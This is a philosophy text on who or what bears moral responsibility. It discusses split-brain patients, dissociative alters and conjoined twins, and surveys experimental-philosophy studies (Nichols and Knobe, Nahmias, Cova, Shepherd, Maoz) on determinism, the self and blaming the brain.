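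But two agents may be inseparable without being one agent. Suppose one of a pair of conjoined twins steals a necklace while the other protests. The twins are two people and only one is a thief, but any prison that held the thief would also hold the other twin. Most people would probably say that the thief is to blame and that the state must find some other way to respond. So someone can deserve blame even when nobody can fairly punish her, and the difficulty of punishing Jennifer separately doesn't show that she and Robin are one person.

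If alters were persons, treatment would raise a similar problem. Therapists who tried to merge Jennifer with Robin might be ending somebody's life to cure somebody else. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke note that we criticise alters for their lack of unity, and that it would otherwise be hard to see why they need a cure. Someone who believed that alters were separate persons could insist that they need only learn to live together, as flatmates do. But alters who share one past, one set of skills and one future have a reason to want unity that flatmates don't have.

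### Agents and bodies

The case of the conjoined twins is compatible with holism about agents, because each twin is a whole agent who answers for what she does. If Robin and Jennifer really were two persons, a holist could say the same about them. Holism doesn't imply that there is exactly one agent in each human body.

If Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke are right, these cases don't even require that concession. Jennifer has a name and a character, but she is a state of Grimsley, and Grimsley is responsible for what she does in that state. A bias has neither a name nor a character, so it is an even worse candidate for separate blame.

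The split-brain patient is the harder case for a holist, because Schechter thinks each of the two thinkers is an agent and so is the person they make up. If the right-hemisphere thinker were to blame for the shove, a part of a person would bear responsibility. A holist could compare that thinker to a professor in a university department, who is part of the department and also a whole agent. The department's responsibility for its decisions doesn't cancel hers.

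This reply saves holism only by allowing that a part of an agent can be responsible if it is itself an agent. It still excludes the habit system, the tumour and the cognitive control network from responsibility, because none of them can understand reasons. Whether it excludes the right-hemisphere thinker depends on what that thinker can understand, and experiments with pictures of keys and rings are too simple to show this.

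## Where do ordinary people draw the boundary of the self?

Arguments about who bears responsibility often rely on what most people would say. A holist expects people to blame the man whose left hand shoved his neighbour, whatever they know about his right hemisphere. An opponent can point out that people also say "my brain made me do it". Experimental philosophers test these claims by giving people short stories and asking who caused what or how much someone is to blame.

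### A murderer in Universe A

Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, described two universes to undergraduates at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including human decisions. Philosophers call this *determinism*. If John decides to have French fries, then given the past, he had to decide that. In Universe B, the same is true of everything except human decisions. Over 90 per cent of the students thought Universe B was more like ours.

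Some students then answered a general question about whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 14 per cent said yes. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary, and 72 per cent said that he was fully morally responsible. The majority answers conflict, because Bill can't be responsible if nobody in his universe can. In a small follow-up, Nichols and Knobe explained the conflict to 19 people and asked which judgement they would keep. Ten kept the general judgement, and nine kept the judgement that a murderer like Bill is responsible.

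Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger at Bill had distorted people's judgement. In another experiment, 64 per cent said that a serial rapist in Universe A could be fully responsible, but only 23 per cent said so of a man who cheats on his taxes. Cova, in *A Defense of Natural Compatibilism*, reports that other researchers have struggled to repeat this result. A 2014 meta-analysis found that emotion made very little difference. Patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotional reactions also judged cases like Bill's much as healthy people did. Researchers have found the gap between the general question and the story about Bill in several countries, so it needs another explanation.

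Both questions assume that the responsible party would be a person. They concern what makes a person responsible, and they bear on who or what is responsible only if people are reluctant to hold anyone responsible in Universe A because they think the person isn't really the one acting.

### Three conceptions of the self

In *Free Will and the Bounds of the Self*, Knobe and Nichols propose that a complete causal explanation of a decision can seem to leave the person out, and that whether it does depends on what people count as part of her.

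They describe three conceptions of the self. On the *bodily* conception, a person is everything from the skin inwards, much as animalists think. On the *psychological* conception, she consists of her memories, desires, convictions and other mental states, and a broken foot is a problem she faces. On the *executive* conception, she is separate even from her mental states. If a man longs to be a famous guitarist but has terrible stage fright, both the longing and the fear are part of his situation. He is something further that considers them and chooses, and he can overrule any of his mental states.

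If cognitive science explained a decision entirely by someone's beliefs and desires, the psychological conception of the self would imply that the person made the decision, while the executive conception would imply that she had no role in it.

Knobe and Nichols think people switch between these conceptions depending on how closely they look. An office block can seem to be part of Microsoft when seen from across a city, but someone studying its bricks and mortar may find it bizarre that a building could be part of a corporation. Knobe and Nichols predict that people will likewise count John's emotions as part of him when considering a whole situation, but not when looking closely at one of his movements.

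Knobe and Nichols tested where people draw the boundary of the self by asking them to rate statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Thirty people in a New York park judged whether John caused his eye to blink. The average rating was 5.5 when he was signalling to a friend and 2.6 when he was startled and upset. In another study, 41 students read that John's hand trembled because he thought about asking his boss for a promotion. They tended to agree that his thoughts caused the trembling (5.8) but not that John did (3.76).

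In the next study, John has a nerve disease, and a spasm makes his arm push a glass off a table. People tended to deny that John caused his arm to twitch (2.0) but to agree that he caused the loud noise when the glass hit the floor (4.8). Knobe and Nichols then varied both the movement and its consequences. A bee lands next to John, who is afraid of bees, and his hand either withdraws, presumably because he chooses to move it, or trembles. In half of the versions, the movement also knocks over a glass of milk.

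| What John's hand did | Agreement that John caused his hand to move | Agreement that John caused the milk to spill |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew | 6.10 | 4.95 |
| Trembled | 3.95 | 5.48 |

Knobe and Nichols say they could not find another explanation for the full pattern, but the word "caused" may explain it. Saying that someone caused his own hand to move suggests that he moved it on purpose, whereas we say that someone caused milk to spill even when it was an accident. Participants may have had the same idea of John throughout and understood the two sentences differently. The studies were also small, with 30 to 43 people in each.

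Knobe and Nichols's last experiment doesn't depend on this contrast. Participants read about a computer with a robotic hand that could press a button to stop electric shocks to a rat, although all its software directed it not to move. They also read about John, whose hand was in the same position and whose thoughts, desires and urges, conscious and unconscious, were all against moving it. People mostly denied that the computer might still move its hand (2.48) but tended to think that John might (4.85). Knobe and Nichols infer that people believe in a self that can ignore all its mental states. Participants may instead have found it hard to believe that nothing in John wanted to help the rat, or expected him to change his mind.

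If people do think of themselves as executives, their view is open to the homunculus objection and to Watson's point that nobody can stand back from all her values at once. So the executive conception might explain why people are tempted to say that the driver's brain, and not the driver, ran the red light, but it wouldn't show that they are right.

### The fear of being bypassed

Nahmias agrees that people worry about the self having no part in what they do, but he thinks the worry comes from misunderstanding determinism. People take it to mean *bypassing*, in which a person's beliefs and desires make no difference to her actions. In Universe A, beliefs and desires do affect actions. Bill kills his family because he wants to be with his secretary, and he presumably would not have done it without that desire. This is clear from the story but not from the general question, which could explain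 why so many more people held Bill responsible.

In an experiment that Cova describes, Nahmias asked people about the inhabitants of an imaginary planet. When told that psychologists there had discovered that the inhabitants' thoughts, desires and plans completely cause their decisions, 77 per cent of participants said that the inhabitants deserved credit or blame for what they did. When told that neuroscientists had discovered that neural processes completely cause the decisions, only 19 per cent said so. Both versions were deterministic, but people seem to have treated the neural processes as a rival to the inhabitants' reasons, much as people who commit the double-subject fallacy treat the brain as a rival to the person.

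Nahmias and Dylan Murray then asked participants directly whether people's desires and beliefs affect what they do in a universe like A. Participants who thought these had no effect also tended to deny free will and responsibility, and this misunderstanding statistically accounted for the differences between scenarios.

Two objections followed. David Rose and Shaun Nichols found that the answers better fitted the reverse order, in which people first decide that nobody in Universe A is responsible and then conclude that wants make no difference there. Gunnar Björnsson found that people who agreed that wants have no effect were slightly more likely to agree with a seemingly contradictory statement, that earlier events work *through* what people believe and want.

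Cova answers Björnsson by suggesting that participants read "what he wants" as "what he really wants". In Cova's own experiment, a neuroscientist gets a neighbour to kill the neuroscientist's aunt by controlling the neighbour's body, giving him an irresistible urge to kill her, or offering him money he badly needs. Participants rated statements from −3 to 3. When the neighbour was the aunt's friend, his average responsibility rating was −2.38 for body control, −1.94 for the planted urge and 2.21 for the money. Participants also tended to agree that the neighbour's wants were bypassed when he acted on the planted urge.

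People apparently treated the planted urge as foreign and the decision to take the money as the neighbour's own, so they don't count every desire in someone's head as fully his. This fits a version of the psychological conception on which only some mental states belong to the real self. An executive conception could also explain it, because an irresistible urge would leave the executive nothing to decide.

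Cova answers Rose and Nichols with a simulation. He generated answers for 200 imaginary participants whose beliefs about bypassing determined their judgements about free will, then added random errors, especially to the answers about bypassing. The software he used to compare explanations selected the wrong causal order. This is a good reason not to reject Nahmias's account just because another model fits the data better, but it also makes it harder to support the account with the same kind of statistics.

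Better support comes from studies that ask about brains but also mention the person's reasons. Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, told students about Jill, who wears a cap that lets neuroscientists use her brain activity to predict all her decisions before she is aware of making them. Jill thinks about how to vote and sometimes tries to trick the scientists by changing her mind, but they predict that as well. Of the 122 students included in the analysis, 91 per cent agreed that she voted for Governor of her own free will and 90 per cent that she was responsible for how she voted. Only 19 per cent thought that people would not be morally responsible for their actions if such technology existed. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It’s OK if ‘my brain made me do it’*, conclude that most people don't see such predictions as a threat to free will unless they suggest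 that someone is manipulating the person.

The students were much more willing to regard Jill as free than other participants were to regard the people on the imaginary planet as free. One difference is that Jill's story shows her deliberating, while the neuroscientists on the planet mention only neural processes. Nahmias and Thompson think people judge an action unfree when its causes seem to exclude the person's reasons, not merely when they learn that it depended on the person's brain.

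Jill's story may have succeeded partly because readers didn't fully accept it. Cova discusses a 2020 study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues, in which participants read about people whose actions a supercomputer could predict perfectly, or who lived in a universe that repeats itself for ever. Only 47 per cent of those who read about a specific person said there was no chance he would do anything else. Of those who said this, 62 per cent still rated him above the midpoint for full moral responsibility, and 24 per cent rated him below it. Among people who accepted the determinism in the general versions, 41 per cent gave ratings above the midpoint and 44 per cent below.

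### Conscious control or lasting values?

People who worry about bypassing could care about all of a person's mental states or only some of them. *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* (Shepherd, 2014) compared how much conscious control matters with how much it matters that an action fits a person's lasting values. Participants read about Jim, who punches Larry after losing a bet to him. Jim is either a violent man with "KILL" tattooed on his fist or a pacifist who teaches conflict resolution.

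In the first experiment, 166 people read about Jim, who has a neurological defect that lets him respond to things on his right without consciously seeing them. They rated from 1 to 6 whether he punched Larry of his own free will. When Larry was on the side Jim could see, the average was 5.64 if Jim was described as violent and 5.06 if he was described as a pacifist. When Larry was on Jim's right, the averages were 4.17 and 4.21. Jim's character made no significant difference. But 40 of the 99 people who read the version with Larry on the right thought that Jim was aware of punching him.

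Shepherd therefore made the lack of conscious control more obvious in the second experiment, with 144 people. Jim's left hand does things he can't consciously control, such as unbuttoning his shirt while his right hand buttons it up. Conscious control affected ratings of free will much more than character did. When Jim threw the punch with his right hand, the ratings averaged 5.80 for the violent man and 5.37 for the pacifist. When the left hand threw it, they fell to 2.91 and 2.14.

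For the left-handed punch, participants tended to say that the violent man deserved blame (4.23) and the pacifist didn't (3.20), even though they didn't think the violent man threw it of his own free will. Shepherd suspects that the violent man's nasty character made them want to blame him. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that participants were right to see the punch as fitting the rest of his personality. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct, but on either one, ordinary people don't restrict blame to what the conscious mind controls.

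Shepherd concedes that some participants may not have thought of the left hand as part of Jim. If so, their low ratings could mean that they thought Jim did nothing, rather than that he did something without free will. This is a version of the question about the split-brain patient, and asking participants only about Jim can't answer it.

In the third experiment, 179 people read about machines that look and behave exactly like human beings. One of them, Sal, finds a wallet and either returns or steals it. When the story said that the machines were conscious, the average rating for free will was 4.98, compared with 2.97 when it said they were not. Ratings of moral responsibility followed the same pattern. Shepherd concludes that people care about more than what consciousness enables someone to do. If that is right, ordinary opinion goes further than Levy's consciousness thesis, which doesn't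 depend on what experience feels like. But the story also said that the unconscious machines didn't consciously deliberate, which participants may have taken to mean they didn't weigh reasons at all.

### "His brain makes him"

If people are inclined to see the brain as a rival to the person, describing it as a rival might make them more lenient. Maoz and colleagues tested this with a story about a driver who hit and badly injured a man. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the driver was guilty of assault with intent to kill. In every version, an area of his brain linked to aggression was unusually active. In one wording, his brain makes him have aggressive feelings more often than most people, and he often struggles with his brain. In the other, he has such feelings and struggles with himself.

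The first study had 609 participants. Those who read that his brain made him feel aggressive gave an average rating of 4.28, compared with 4.56 for the others. The difference was statistically significant, but a second analysis suggested that the data were about twice as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one. The wording didn't change the prison sentences that participants recommended.

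Maoz and colleagues calculated that they would need 1,794 people to detect an effect of this size reliably, so they ran two more studies with at least that many and registered their plans in advance. In one, about a flowerpot that fell from a window and hit someone, the average rating was 3.34 with the wording that set the brain against the person and 3.28 without it. The other repeated the original driving story with 1,810 people, and the averages were 4.09 with that wording and 4.15 without it. What the driver did mattered far more, with an average of 6.04 if he shouted that he was going to kill the man and 2.17 if he braked and cried out in alarm.

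The first result was most likely a fluke. But the two wordings were quite similar, and Maoz and colleagues point out that a defence lawyer would probably make the argument much more explicitly. All the participants also read that part of the defendant's brain was overactive, so the studies can't show whether such evidence matters in itself, as evidence of a gene variant did, slightly, for the judges who read about it.

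Participants in the flowerpot study also said whether they thought a person, or a person's mind, was separate from the brain. Only about 9 per cent gave dualist answers. On some of these questions, people with more dualist views judged the defendant more guilty when the facts were unclear, though one might have expected them to be readier to blame his brain.

### What can people's answers settle?

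Cova distinguishes several ways ordinary judgements could matter to philosophy. They might only settle who has the burden of proof, as *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2006) suggests. They might be evidence about responsibility that other evidence could outweigh. Or they might help determine what the word "responsibility" refers to, in which case a theory that ignored them would be about something else.

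If ordinary intuitions settle only who bears the burden of proof, someone who wants to blame the brain has the harder task. Participants readily held Bill and Jill responsible, although they knew that earlier events or brain activity fixed what each did. But a holist who thinks consciousness is irrelevant to responsibility must also explain Shepherd's results.

The second and third ways give the experiments more weight, but the experimental results conflict. If ordinary use determines what responsibility is, it is hard to see what it determines for Universe A, where 14 per cent of people attribute responsibility when asked one way and 72 per cent when asked another. Nichols and Knobe also point out that people could apply their own standards correctly and still be mistaken because the standards are faulty, as many psychologists think happens when people judge probabilities.

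None of these experiments asked people to choose between blaming a person and blaming a part of one. Participants rated whether Jim was to blame, but not whether his hand was. Even a direct question would tell us mainly how people assign blame, which matters to anyone trying to persuade a jury. Even if nine in ten people blamed an epileptic driver's cortex for a crash, the cortex still couldn't have recognised a reason to stop.
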